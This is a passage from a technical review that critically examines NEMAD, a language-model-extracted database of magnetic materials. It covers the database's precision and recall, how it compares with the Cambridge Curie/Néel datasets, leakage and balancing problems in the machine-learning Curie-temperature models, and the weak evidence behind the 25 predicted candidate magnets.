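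The database has fields for magnetization and coercivity but none for magnetic anisotropy, so users cannot calculate the hardness parameter κ from it, which requires the anisotropy constant K1. They can at least use the structural fields to exclude cubic crystals. Itani and colleagues write in their introduction that anyone studying permanent magnets needs to know all three properties, and they criticize earlier automatically generated databases for lacking this information.

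The magnetization listed in the table equals the saturation magnetization only if the applied magnetic field was strong enough, and it may have been measured far below room temperature. The table has no columns for the applied field or the measurement temperature.

The 2024 version classifies a material with only a Néel temperature as an antiferromagnet, and normally classifies one with a Curie temperature as a ferromagnet. Many ferrimagnets have a reported Curie temperature, so they are classified as ferromagnets too. *MagTrace* (2026), a paper about tracking magnetic order through the literature, points out that NEMAD records at most the kind of order, not its full description. MAGNDATA, the main hand-curated collection of measured magnetic orders, had only 2,447 entries in October 2026.

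### Why a coercivity value needs a history

Coercivity is the hardest field to interpret, though it looks like the most useful one for a magnet designer. An entry with a coercivity of 200 Oe (0.02 T) might describe a compound with weak anisotropy, or an excellent compound in the form of a large single crystal, which has little coercivity. Ranking the entries by coercivity would put both compounds near the bottom.

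A high coercivity is more informative, because it cannot exceed the anisotropy field. Take a compound with a magnetization of 1 T and a coercivity of 10,000 Oe, or 1 T. Its anisotropy constant must be at least

K1 ≥ (1 T × 1 T) / (2 × 4π × 10⁻⁷ T·m/A) ≈ 0.4 MJ/m³,

provided that the anisotropy comes from the crystal and not from the shape of the particles. This is less than half of the 1 MJ/m³ that a strong magnet compound needs, but it would be a reason to look further.

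Even this reasoning fails without the measurement temperature. Physicists often study new compounds at a few kelvin, where coercivity is usually much higher than at the 450 K of a hot motor. A user who found a coercivity of 10,000 Oe in NEMAD would have to open the original paper to learn whether it was measured at a temperature relevant to a car's motor. There are also few values, since the soft-magnet study had only 1,736 usable records with both a coercivity and a Curie temperature.

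Adding fields for grain size, heat treatment and temperature would help only if the software could fill them correctly. A paper may describe the heat treatment in its methods section, label the samples A to D, and give the coercivities in a table several pages later. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) describes linking such facts as one of the less developed parts of automated extraction, and one that often causes difficulty for users of the resulting databases.

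### The accuracy check

Itani and colleagues picked 200 random entries from the 2024 version and compared them with the original articles. They report an overall precision of 0.97, which would mean 194 correct entries and 6 wrong ones. With a sample of this size, the standard error is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 200) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method because the result is so close to 100%, runs from about 94% to 99%. The 26,706 entries would then include around 800 wrong ones, though the true number could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,700.

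The result also depends on what the team counted as an error. The main text gives only the overall precision, and the details are in a supplement. If 97% is the share of values that are correct, rather than the share of entries with no errors, an entry with five values has a 14% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.97⁵).

A precision above 90% is plausible for this kind of work. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) used two independent models to check 500 records from a database of 3,137 superconducting materials. In 93.4% of them, the value was in the source text and the text was about the right compound. Only 91.8% were measurements, and the others were predictions. Mixing measurements and predictions would be a serious fault in a magnet database, since a predicted Curie temperature can be far from the real one. NEMAD has a field to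 guard against this, but it applies to the whole article, and an experimental paper can also contain calculated values.

### What the database misses

Itani and colleagues describe the method as having high precision and recall, but they give no figure for recall, which, unlike precision, reflects how much the model left out. The recall values in their paper are for a model that classifies materials.

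The closest thing to a measurement of recall comes from the earlier tool. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 random articles that it had passed over, and 13 qualified for the database. The tool had passed over about 17,500 articles, so it probably missed around 2,300 suitable ones, compared with the 2,035 it turned into entries. Its recall was therefore about 47%, though it could be anywhere from 36% to 60% because the check covered only 100 articles.

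The relevant sentences in the missed articles tended to be long and complicated, and the 500-token limit could cut them short. Many of these articles gave their temperatures in tables or images, which the tool could not read. NEMAD's later workflow includes tables and nearly the full text, so its recall should be better. It still works from text alone, so it would miss a Curie temperature that appears only as a kink in a graph.

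For a magnet search, poor recall may do more harm than a few wrong entries. A researcher can correct a wrong entry by reading one paper, but will not know to look for a compound that is missing from the database.

### The Cambridge datasets

Researchers at the University of Cambridge had collected magnetic transition temperatures before large language models were available. *Auto-generated materials database of Curie and Néel temperatures via semi-supervised relationship extraction* (Court and Cole, 2018) used ChemDataExtractor, a toolkit that relies mainly on hand-written rules for recognizing phrases such as "a Curie temperature of". Snowball, a small learning algorithm, handled some of the sentences that the rules missed. *A dataset of Curie and Néel temperatures auto-generated with ChemDataExtractor* (Kelly and Cole, 2025) repeated the work using a newer version of Snowball for all the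 extraction.

| | Articles | Records | Distinct compounds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 2018 | 68,078 | 39,822 | 17,097 | 73% | 56% |
| Cambridge, 2025 | 108,181 | 56,037 | 18,819 | 72% | 61% |
| NEMAD, 2024 | about 40,000 | 26,706 | about 16,800 | 97% | Not reported |

Court and Cole checked 200 records for precision and counted a record as wrong if any part of it was wrong. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points on either side of 73%, so chance cannot explain the gap with NEMAD's 97%. The 2025 Cambridge dataset has nearly 16,000 wrong records, compared with about 800 in the 2024 version of NEMAD. Language models have made extraction much more precise, but it is unclear whether they also find more of the data, because only the Cambridge teams measured recall for their databases. Kelly and Cole measured it on 230 articles,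 and Court and Cole on 50.

The two Cambridge datasets share only 3,740 compounds, about a fifth of either. The teams drew on partly different publishers and years, and the software must also have recorded some compounds under different or mistaken names. Imperfect recall alone cannot explain the small overlap, because if each dataset held a random 60% of the same compounds, they would share about 60% of their contents.

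Some of the errors would mislead a magnet search. Physicists write Tc for both the Curie temperature of a ferromagnet and the temperature at which a superconductor loses its superconductivity, and the 2018 software could not tell them apart. The term "Curie temperature" is itself ambiguous, because it can also mean the temperature at which a material loses its ferroelectric order, an alignment of electric dipoles rather than magnetic moments. The 2018 dataset has 920 records for bismuth ferrite, BiFeO₃, from which Court and Cole calculated an average Curie temperature of 1,097 K. This agrees with the accepted value, as they note, but that value is the ferroelectric Curie temperature. Bismuth ferrite is an antiferromagnet with a Néel temperature of about 644 K. Someone who searched the dataset for rare-earth-free ferromagnets would find it listed with a higher Curie temperature than iron.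 A language model that receives the whole article has a better chance of avoiding this mistake, which may be part of the reason for NEMAD's higher precision.

*A rule-free workflow for the automated generation of databases from scientific literature* (Gilligan, Cobelli and colleagues, 2023) compared extracted Curie temperatures with hand-curated ones for 262 compounds. The average error was about 50 K, both for the paper's own tool and for the 2018 Cambridge dataset. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was more than twice as high, so most values were close and a few were wrong by hundreds of degrees. The extracted data also had a suspicious peak near 300 K, probably because many papers mention room temperature in the same sentence as the Curie temperature.

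Gilligan and colleagues had chosen a tool that could only select words from the text, because a generative model, the kind behind NEMAD, can invent a value that appears nowhere in the paper. NEMAD's high precision suggests that invented values are rare, but a user cannot easily rule one out for a particular entry. The 2024 version of NEMAD gives only the DOI, so checking an entry means searching the article. The 2025 Cambridge dataset and Lu's database store the sentence that each value came from.

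### Cleaning the data for use

A correct entry may still be in a form that a computer cannot use. Burganova, Piyanzina and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect prediction and screening of frustrated magnetic materials using machine learning*, wanted NEMAD's Néel and Curie–Weiss temperatures to look for frustrated magnets. In these materials, competing interactions keep the magnetic moments from settling into a simple order, and the ratio of the two temperatures measures this competition. They started from more than 33,000 records with 19 fields, which matches neither published version of NEMAD and may have been an intermediate release.

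The team says the data needed "extensive curation". Many material names included comments about synthesis conditions, particle size, isotopes or sample form. The team removed these comments and rewrote the names as valid chemical formulas. They then averaged duplicate measurements and discarded inconsistent records and compositions with conflicting values.

Burganova and colleagues finished with 3,942 compounds for the Néel temperature and 2,378 for the Curie–Weiss temperature. Many of the original 33,000 records are duplicates or describe ferromagnets, which have no Néel temperature, so most of the reduction does not reflect errors. A fairer comparison is with the 5,389 distinct antiferromagnets that Itani and colleagues used from the smaller 2024 version of the database. Burganova and colleagues started with more records but kept 27% fewer compounds for the Néel temperature. About 1,500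 of these contain no rare earths, but antiferromagnets are of no direct use as permanent magnets.

The comments that they deleted are the kind of information needed to interpret a coercivity value. Some of the sample histories missing from NEMAD's other fields are therefore in the composition field, as loose text. A team studying coercivity could try to move them into separate fields before cleaning the names.

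## How well models trained on the database predict Curie temperatures

NEMAD lists only compounds that somebody has made and measured. To estimate Curie temperatures for other compounds, Itani and colleagues trained machine-learning models that need only a chemical formula. In the 2025 version, one model sorts materials into ferromagnets, antiferromagnets and non-magnets with 90% accuracy. Others predict the Curie temperature with an average error of 56 K and the Néel temperature with an average error of 38 K. The team tested the models on compounds held back from training, but the errors are likely to be larger for compounds unlike those in the database.

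### Turning a formula into numbers

A learning algorithm needs every compound in the same numerical form. The 2024 version, which explains the method in more detail, starts with 84 numbers, one for each element in the database. Each number is the fraction of the compound's atoms that belong to that element. The formula Nd2Fe14B has 17 atoms, so the calculation goes as follows:

| Feature | Calculation for Nd2Fe14B | Value |
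|---|---|---|
| Neodymium fraction | 2/17 | 0.118 |
| Iron fraction | 14/17 | 0.824 |
| Boron fraction | 1/17 | 0.059 |
| Each of the other 81 fractions | 0/17 | 0 |
| Average atomic number | (2 × 60 + 14 × 26 + 1 × 5)/17 | 28.8 |
| L2 norm | √(0.118² + 0.824² + 0.059²) | 0.834 |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p, summed over the three fractions p | 0.578 |
| Total share of iron, cobalt and nickel | 14/17 | 0.824 |
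| Total share of rare earths | 2/17 | 0.118 |

The L2 norm and the entropy measure how evenly the atoms are divided among the elements. A pure element has a norm of 1 and an entropy of 0, while an equal mixture of five elements has a norm of 0.45 and an entropy of 1.61. The team also averaged the elements' atomic weights, electronegativities, magnetic moments and positions in the periodic table, in the same way as the atomic number.

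These numbers don't depend on where the atoms sit. Body-centred cubic iron is ferromagnetic and face-centred cubic iron is not, but both have the same features. Leaving out the structure does let the models make predictions for any formula, even if nobody knows what crystal it would form.

### The three kinds of model

A decision tree sorts compounds using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the iron fraction is above 0.5. Its prediction for a compound is the average Curie temperature of the training compounds with the same answers. A single tree is unreliable because a few unusual training compounds can change which questions it uses.

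A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data. The New Hampshire team used 1,000 trees to predict temperatures. The team also used a program called XGBoost to build 500 boosted trees, which work in sequence. Each new tree predicts the errors left by the previous ones, and the program adds 8% of that correction to the total.

A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and adjusts the weights until its predictions fit the training data. The team trained 30 networks, each with eight hidden layers, and averaged their predictions, which worked better than using one.

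### Sorting magnets from non-magnets

The 90% accuracy is an average over three unequal classes. In the 2024 test, the random forest correctly identified 96% of the non-magnetic materials and 90% of the ferromagnets, but only 76% of the antiferromagnets. Of the materials it labelled ferromagnetic, 90% were ferromagnetic.

That last figure depends on the share of ferromagnets among the materials being classified. About 42% of the materials in the team's combined set were ferromagnets. The test results imply that the forest wrongly labelled about 7% of the other materials as ferromagnetic. At the same error rates, in a collection of 1,000 materials with only 100 ferromagnets, it would correctly label 90 of them and mislabel about 66 other materials as ferromagnetic, so only 58% of the materials it labelled ferromagnetic would be ferromagnets.

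The source of the non-magnetic examples may also have made the task easier. They all came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed properties, where formulas have whole-number ratios. The magnetic examples came from papers, which often describe compounds with small amounts of an added element, written with decimal subscripts. A model could get some answers right by using this difference, without learning anything about magnetism.

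### Errors in the predicted temperatures

The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the predicted temperature ŷ and the measured one y. The other usual measure, R², compares the model with the crude method of predicting the average temperature ȳ for every compound:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average every time has an R² of 0. If three magnets have Curie temperatures of 300, 600 and 900 K and a model predicts 320, 600 and 840 K, the errors are 20, 0 and 60 K, and the mean absolute error is 27 K. The squared errors add up to 4,000 and the squared differences from the average temperature add up to 180,000, so R² is 1 − 4,000/180,000, or 0.98.

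For Curie temperatures, the 2025 version gives an R² of 0.87 and an error of 56 K, compared with 2024's best figures of 0.86 and 62 K. For Néel temperatures, the results became slightly worse, from 0.85 and 32 K to 0.83 and 38 K, although the database had more than doubled. The test compounds also changed, so these differences are weak evidence of whether the models improved.

In the 2024 test of the boosted trees, 63% of the predicted Curie temperatures were within 50 K of the measured value, but the root-mean-square error was 105 K, which means that a minority were wrong by a few hundred degrees. A predicted Curie temperature of 600 K is therefore weak evidence that a compound passes the 550 K threshold for a strong magnet.

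Some of the prediction error comes from the measurements. *Machine-Learning Prediction of Curie Temperature from Chemical Compositions of Ferromagnetic Materials* (Jung, Jung and Cole, 2024) reports three independent values for the compound NdFe2 (328, 453 and 578 K). The paper's model predicted 568 K, which is 10 K below the highest value and 240 K above the lowest. Extraction mistakes in NEMAD add to this kind of disagreement, and no model can remove it from the test data.

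### Hot magnets and balanced data

All three of the New Hampshire models underestimated Curie temperatures above 500 K when the team trained them on the full set of ferromagnets. That set has many more materials with low Curie temperatures than with high ones, so the models had fewer high-temperature examples to learn from. Averaging also pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, and a random forest can never predict a temperature above the highest one in its training data.

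Jung and colleagues, who used a different dataset, had the same problem. A line fitted to their results has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of 21 K, so a magnet with a Curie temperature of 1000 K would on average get a prediction of about 920 K. In a magnet search, such errors could put a good candidate below the cut-off.

Itani and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by randomly removing about 3,700 of the roughly 6,100 compounds with Curie temperatures below 300 K. The table gives numbers for the full data before each slash and for the balanced data after it.

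| Model (2024) | R² | Mean absolute error (K) | Root-mean-square error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 / 0.83 | 70 / 72 | 114 / 113 |
| Boosted trees | 0.80 / 0.86 | 66 / 62 | 114 / 105 |
| Neural networks | 0.79 / 0.84 | 63 / 64 | 118 / 110 |

The team concluded that all the models performed better on the balanced data. R² did rise for all three, but the mean absolute error fell only for the boosted trees. The balanced test set also had fewer cold magnets, which changed the test itself. Working back from the table, the standard deviation of the Curie temperatures was about 255 K in the full test set and 281 K in the balanced one. R² measures errors relative to this spread. If the boosted trees' root-mean-square error had stayed at 114 K, their R² would still have risen from 0.80 to

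1 − (114/281)² ≈ 0.84.

Roughly half of the apparent gain therefore comes from the wider spread. Balancing may well improve predictions for compounds with high Curie temperatures, but the team would have to test both versions of each model on the same set of those compounds to find out.

### Near-duplicates in the test set

The team divided the compounds at random, using 60% for training, 20% for choosing the models' settings and 20% for the final test. For the neural networks, they used 80% for training and 20% for testing. They had already merged entries with identical compositions, so the same formula could not appear in both the training and test sets, though similar formulas could.

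Physicists often study a series of compounds in which one element gradually replaces another. For example, the iron-cobalt borides Fe₁.₈Co₀.₂B and Fe₁.₆Co₀.₄B might be in the training set while Fe₁.₇Co₀.₃B is in the test set. A model could then do well by averaging the Curie temperatures of the two neighbours. This ability is useful for fine-tuning a known alloy, but it is little evidence that the model can make accurate predictions for a compound with no close relatives in the database.

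A method called k-nearest neighbours does almost exactly this. It finds the most similar training compounds and averages their temperatures. Ajaib, Nasir and Rehman (2025), in *Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials*, tested it and more elaborate models on the 2024 version of NEMAD. The nearest-neighbour method had a mean absolute error of 74 K, only slightly worse than the 69 K of their neural network. Their best model, a variant of the random forest called Extra Trees, reached 51 K. Predicting the average for every compound would give a root-mean-square error of about 270 K. Nearest neighbours cuts this to 129 K and Extra Trees to 98 K, so similarity alone is enough to get most of the improvement.

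A fairer test would hold back whole families of compounds. For example, the team could remove every compound of iron, cobalt and boron from the training data, then use the model to predict their Curie temperatures. The team could also test the model on data that somebody else collected, as Ajaib and colleagues did with the DS1 dataset. On DS1, the average error of Extra Trees rose from 51 K to about 91 K, and its R² fell from 0.87 to 0.71.

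The 91 K figure is probably a better guide to accuracy on new compounds than the 56 K one, though it could be too low or too high. Ajaib and colleagues do not mention removing compounds that were also in NEMAD, and leaving them in would make the test too easy. On the other hand, the two collections may give different values for the same compound, and that difference would be counted as prediction error.

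Jung and colleagues were stricter about repeats, merging identical compositions before splitting their data. This left about 7,200 compositions, and the error on the test set was 39 K. For a second test, they used compositions from AtomWork, a Japanese database of inorganic materials, that were not in their first dataset. They published 90 randomly chosen examples with predictions above about 600 K. The average difference from the measured value was 6.7%, and 64 of the 90 predictions were too low.

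Even this test can include compounds that closely resemble those in the training data. One of the most accurate predictions was for Nd₁.₉Tb₀.₁Re₀.₁Fe₁₁.₉Co₂B, which is Nd₂Fe₁₄B with a few substitutions. Another was for MnCo₂Ga₀.₅Sn₀.₅, whose composition is halfway between those of two well-known alloys. The training data very likely included compounds similar to each.

The size of the database has so far made less difference to accuracy than one might expect. According to Jung and colleagues, a model that Nelson and Sanvito published in 2019 used about 2,500 compounds and had an error of 57 K and an R² of 0.87, almost the same as the figures for the 2025 NEMAD model. The comparison is rough because the test sets were different. Jung and colleagues also found that their own model kept improving as they added data, with no clear sign of levelling off. More entries should therefore help, but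 perhaps only if they are accurate and cover new kinds of compound.

### Adding the crystal structure

Schoener, Hu and colleagues at the University at Buffalo (2026) tried to supply the missing information about atomic positions. In *A New Workflow for Materials Discovery Bridging the Gap Between Experimental Databases*, they matched NEMAD entries to files in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which give the measured position of every atom in a crystal. They matched entries first by chemical formula alone, then by both formula and space group.

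They used the files to train a graph neural network. It represents each atom as a point with a list of numbers and links it to its neighbours, labelling each link with the distance. In each of three rounds, the network updates an atom's numbers using those of its neighbours. It then averages the numbers over all the atoms and calculates a temperature from the averages. Unlike the New Hampshire models, it can distinguish two crystals with the same formula.

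| Training data | Entries with Curie temperatures | Curie error (K) | Entries with Néel temperatures | Néel error (K) | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEMAD without matching | Not given | 56 | Not given | 38 | 90% |
| Matched by formula | 8,213 | 44.7 | 11,292 | 28.9 | 93% |
| Matched by formula and space group | 3,821 | 37.3 | 5,147 | 22.6 | 95% |

The error in predicted Curie temperature fell by a third, from 56 K to 37.3 K. Crystal structure should help, because the distances between magnetic atoms affect how strongly their moments interact. But the two errors are not directly comparable, because the figures in the first row are the same as those the New Hampshire team had published for its own models and test compounds. The strictest matching left only 3,821 entries with Curie temperatures, and a tenth of those, about 380, formed the test set. Compounds with a well-established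 structure may be easier to predict. Requiring the space groups to agree probably also removed some entries that the language model had extracted wrongly.

Near-duplicates are another problem. The crystal database often has several files for one compound, from different measurements, and more than one of them could match the same NEMAD entry. These copies would have the same Curie temperature and almost the same structure. Schoener and colleagues do not describe keeping such copies on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the network may have seen some of the test compounds during training.

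Itani and colleagues had found a smaller gain in 2024, when they added two structural features to their boosted trees: the crystal system, numbered from 1 to 7, and the space group, numbered from 1 to 230. The error fell from 62 K to 52 K, but again on a smaller set of data (5,176 entries). Either group could separate the effect of structure from the effect of easier data by training a formula-only model on the matched entries and testing both models on the same compounds.

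Schoener and colleagues also tested their network on MAGNDATA, a hand-curated collection of magnetic structures. Most of its compounds are antiferromagnets, so they could test only the Néel predictions. They report that the median error was close to the mean error in their own test, and take this as a sign that the network will work on new materials. But a few large errors raise a mean much more than a median. In the New Hampshire team's 2024 Néel test, the mean error was 32 K although 64% of the predictions were within 20 K, so the median was no more than 20 K. Schoener's network therefore seems to have done worse on MAGNDATA than in the team's own test.

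To make up for the shortage of data, the Buffalo group also took a network that another group had trained to predict formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, and adapted it to predict Néel temperatures. This reduced the error from 28.9 K to 25.6 K for the entries matched by formula, but only from 22.6 K to 22.0 K for the stricter set. On MAGNDATA, the adapted network did slightly worse than the one trained from scratch.

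### What the models rely on

Ajaib and colleagues used a method called SHAP to find which features most affected the model's predictions. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for a compound and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. For example, if the average were 350 K and the prediction for a compound were 700 K, the compound's high iron fraction might account for 200 K of the difference and other features for the remaining 150 K.

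In the SHAP analysis, the average magnetic moment of the elements had the largest effect on the predicted Curie temperature, and the fractions of iron and cobalt also ranked high. A wide spread in the number of f electrons, typical of compounds that combine rare earths with other elements, tended to lower the prediction. These results fit the physics of iron and cobalt magnets. However, SHAP measures how each feature affects the model's prediction rather than the material's actual Curie temperature, and Ajaib and colleagues warn that its results do not always agree with physical intuition, especially for complex oxides.

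They also divided 13,060 materials into four chemical groups and trained a separate model on each:

| Main contents of the group | Materials | R² | Mean absolute error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, cobalt and rare-earth compounds | 4,744 | 0.80 | 87 |
| Oxides | 4,826 | 0.58 | 100 |
| Manganese and nickel alloys | 2,730 | 0.73 | 89 |
| Carbon-rich and phosphorus-rich compounds | 760 | 0.38 | 139 |

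Ajaib and colleagues conclude that separate models improve performance, but by their own figures the separate models do much worse, with a weighted average error of 95 K across the four groups, compared with 51 K for the single model. Each separate model had less data to learn from, although that alone may not explain so large a gap. The poor result for the smallest group matters for magnets without rare earths because that group includes many compounds of iron or cobalt with carbon or phosphorus.

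Belot, Taufour and Sanvito (2023), in *Machine Learning Predictions of High-Curie-Temperature Materials*, trained a random forest on different data. Across all combinations of two or three elements, their model similarly predicted the highest Curie temperatures for materials rich in cobalt or iron. Magnet makers have long known that these two metals keep their magnetism when hot. Rare earths add anisotropy but usually lower the Curie temperature, so ranking compounds by predicted Curie temperature will favour those without rare earths, even if they are magnetically soft.

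## The 25 candidate compounds

Itani and colleagues also used their models to look for magnets outside their own database. In the 2025 version of their work, they report 25 ferromagnets with predicted Curie temperatures above 500 K and 13 antiferromagnets with predicted Néel temperatures above 100 K. The university's announcement prominently features the 25 ferromagnets.

### How the screen worked

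The compounds came from the Materials Project. The 2024 version describes the screen as follows:

1. The team downloaded compounds that the Materials Project marks as magnetic, with their compositions, kinds of magnetic order and stability.
2. They removed every compound that was already in NEMAD.
3. They ran their own classifier on the rest and kept a compound only if the result agreed with the Materials Project's label. This left 602 ferromagnets and 237 antiferromagnets.
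4. They predicted a Curie temperature for each ferromagnet and a Néel temperature for each antiferromagnet.
5. They kept a ferromagnet if the neural networks and the boosted trees both predicted more than 500 K, and an antiferromagnet if the boosted trees predicted more than 100 K.

In 2024, 62 ferromagnets and 19 antiferromagnets passed. The second step probably explains much of the later drop from 62 to 25, because NEMAD had more than doubled in size by 2025 and already contained more of the Materials Project's compounds. The newer models may also have predicted lower temperatures for some compounds.

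Agreement in the third step is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Materials Project's labels come from calculations, many of which start with all the moments parallel and don't include an arrangement with opposed moments. The models in the last step were trained on the same data, so they can repeat its errors.

The team did not check magnetization, anisotropy or the price of the elements at any step. It also did not exclude rare earths, although none of the 22 ferromagnets in the main table of the 2024 version contains any.

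### The paper and the announcement

Itani and colleagues predicted that 25 compounds would remain magnetic at high temperatures. None of the compounds were in NEMAD, because the team had removed everything already in the database before making the list. In 2024, they wrote above their table that experiments had yet to verify the candidates, and they encouraged other researchers to do so. Potier therefore makes two errors in saying that the database includes "25 previously unrecognized compounds that remain magnetic even at high temperatures": the compounds were not in the database, and their magnetism at high temperatures was only a prediction.

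As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published laboratory measurements made to test any of the 25 candidates. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* and the study by Burganova and colleagues later used NEMAD, but both were computational and looked for other kinds of magnet.

Physicists had made and measured some of the compounds on the 2024 list decades earlier. The examples below all come from the main table of the 2024 version, so some may not be among the final 25. Well-known compounds are the most likely to have dropped out as the database grew.

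### Old compounds on the 2024 list

Thirteen of the 22 ferromagnets in the table are cobalt-based Heusler compounds or mixtures of them. Heusler compounds are named after Friedrich Heusler, who reported the first magnetic ones in 1903. They typically have the formula X₂YZ and a cubic crystal structure. The Materials Project orders the elements differently from most papers, so Co₂MnSi appears in the table as MnCo₂Si and Co₂FeAl as AlFeCo₂.

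Co₂MnSi is one of the most studied members of the family. *Magnetoelastic and Magnetostrictive Properties of Co2XAl Heusler Compounds* (2020) cites a 1971 study by Webster of Heusler alloys containing cobalt and manganese. The measured Curie temperature of Co₂MnSi is 985 K. The boosted trees came close, predicting 991 K, but the neural networks predicted 823 K and the random forest 662 K.

This compound is well known, so it should have been removed with the other known materials. Either NEMAD's extraction missed it, or the team's comparison failed to match MnCo₂Si with Co₂MnSi. The random forest predicted 662 K, so it was almost certainly not trained on the correct value of 985 K. Each of the forest's 1,000 trees was trained on a random sample containing about 63% of the training compounds, and a fully grown tree reproduces the temperature of any compound in its sample. If the training data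 had included Co₂MnSi at 985 K, about 630 trees would have predicted 985 K. The other 370 would have had to average about 110 K for the forest to predict 662 K, which is implausible for a compound that is half cobalt. The simplest explanation is a gap in the database, though the team could also have set the compound aside for testing.

The antiferromagnets include TiFeO₃, the common mineral ilmenite, which has a Néel temperature a little under 60 K. The neural networks predicted 60 K, but the boosted trees predicted 137 K, which was enough to put it on the list.

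For Co₂MnSi and ilmenite, "previously unrecognized" can mean only that they were missing from NEMAD. The phrase would suit a compound that somebody had made without measuring its magnetism. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, looked for such compounds, according to *Discovery of new high Curie temperature ferromagnets from database analysis* (2021), a summary from the US Critical Materials Institute (CMI). They compiled the known ordering temperatures of cobalt compounds and identified crystal structures in which every measured compound was ferromagnetic. They then tested compounds that had those structures but whose magnetism nobody had reported, and found two new ferromagnets, TaCo₂Ga, with a Curie temperature of 300 K, and La₆Co₁₃Bi, with one of 550 K.

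### A simple rule as a yardstick

Physicists could already estimate the Curie temperatures of many cobalt Heusler compounds without machine learning. *Geometric, electronic, and magnetic structure of Co2FeSi* plotted the known values against the compounds' magnetic moments and found nearly a straight line. *Competition of L21 and XA Ordering in Fe2CoAl Heusler Alloy* (2019) gives the line, which it credits to Wurmehl and colleagues, as

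Tc = 23 + 181M,

where Tc is in kelvin and M is the moment of one formula unit in Bohr magnetons, the usual atomic unit. For many of these compounds, M is simply the number of valence electrons minus 24. In Co₂MnSi, each cobalt atom has nine, manganese has seven and silicon has four, which makes 29. M is therefore 5, and the rule gives 23 + 181 × 5 = 928 K.

The table compares this rule with the three models. The measured values for Co₂MnSi and Co₂MnAl come from *First-principles study of exchange stiffness constant of half-metallic Heusler alloys Co2MnZ* (2024), and those for Co₂FeAl from *Temperature-dependent Gilbert damping of Co2FeAl thin films* (2017).

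| Compound | Neural networks (K) | Boosted trees (K) | Random forest (K) | Simple rule (K) | Measured (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co₂MnSi | 823 | 991 | 662 | 928 | 985 |
| Co₂FeAl | 912 | 928 | 907 | 928 | 810–900 |
| Co₂MnAl | 805 | 757 | 700 | 747 | 726 |
| Co₂TaAl | 729 | 609 | 516 | 385 | 300 for its relative TaCo₂Ga |

For the first three compounds, the boosted trees did about as well as the rule, which is a respectable result for a model given no information about crystal structure. It also compares well with the physics calculations in *First-principles study of exchange stiffness constant of half-metallic Heusler alloys Co2MnZ*, which gave 1190 K for Co₂MnSi and 1090 K for Co₂MnAl in their ordered forms, hundreds of degrees too high.

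The measured Curie temperature of Co₂FeAl varies because it depends on how the atoms are arranged. *Temperature-dependent Gilbert damping of Co2FeAl thin films* reports 810, 890 and 900 K for three films with different degrees of order. Calculations in the same paper gave 810 K when iron and aluminium atoms swap places freely and 950 K when each has its own sites. The crystal also starts to lose its order above 800 K, which makes the Curie temperature harder to measure. A model that uses only the formula predicts the same temperature for all these versions.

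The predictions for Co₂TaAl are more doubtful. All three models predict a Curie temperature above 500 K, but the rule gives only 385 K. The rule comes from compounds of lighter metals and may not hold for tantalum, but TaCo₂Ga supports the lower figure. It contains gallium, which has the same number of valence electrons as aluminium, and it loses its magnetic order at about room temperature. The models probably overestimate the Curie temperature of Co₂TaAl because half of its atoms are cobalt. They may also overestimate that of NbAlCo₂, which has the same electron count and for which they predict 605–770 K.

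### The anisotropy of cubic candidates

A Curie temperature of 985 K is more than enough for a hot motor. Co₂MnSi's magnetization is also high enough for a strong magnet, but its anisotropy is far too low. Friedel, Ghanbaja and colleagues (2026), in *Epitaxial Co2MnSi with intrinsic magnetocrystalline anisotropy*, grew a well-ordered film 20 nanometres thick and measured a saturation magnetization of 996 kA/m, or 1.25 T. The upper bound on the energy product is then about 310 kJ/m³, three fifths of the bound for Nd₂Fe₁₄B. However, the first anisotropy constant was only −8.1 kJ/m³. (The minus sign concerns which directions are easy, so only the size matters here.) The hardness parameter is therefore

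κ = √(0.0081/1.25) ≈ 0.08,

slightly below iron's. To reach a κ of 1, the compound would need about 150 times as much anisotropy. Even this comparison flatters it, because the energy barrier between two easy axes in the plane of the film is only a quarter of the anisotropy constant, or about 2 kJ/m³.

Friedel and colleagues want to use Co₂MnSi to carry spin waves (ripples in the direction of the magnetization) through strips as narrow as 50 nanometres, not to make a permanent magnet. Only electrons of one spin direction conduct electricity in the compound, and its spin waves lose little energy, so it suits experimental computing devices. Confirming these properties took decades because they depend on almost exactly the right composition and atomic order.

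Related cubic Heusler compounds like Co₂MnAl also have very small anisotropy, which *Surface properties of Co2MnAl Heusler alloy* (2025) attributes to weak spin-orbit coupling and to the small effect of the surrounding atoms on the 3d electrons. In *Magnetic and structural anisotropies of Co2FeAl Heusler alloy epitaxial thin films*, Gabor, Petrisor and colleagues (2011) found the anisotropy pattern expected of a cubic crystal, plus two additional anisotropies, each with a single axis. They linked one to the film's chemical uniformity and the other, tentatively, to its magnetic field. Neither additional anisotropy is a reason to expect a solid block of Co₂FeAl to be a hard magnet.

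Screening for Curie temperature alone is not enough to identify permanent magnets. The clearest example is Co₂FeSi, which is not in the 2024 table. Its Curie temperature of 1100 K is higher than iron's, but it is magnetically soft, according to *Half-metallic ferromagnetism with high magnetic moment and high Curie temperature in Co2FeSi*.

Another candidate, VFeCoGe, has four elements in equal amounts. Predictions of 609–729 K for its Curie temperature are believable because its relative CoFeCrGe has a measured Curie temperature of 866 K. The simple rule is no help here, since it would put CoFeCrGe 300 K too low. But *Equiatomic quaternary Heusler alloys* (2016) reports that CoFeCrGe's magnetization curve showed no hysteresis, so it too is soft.

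### The elements they contain

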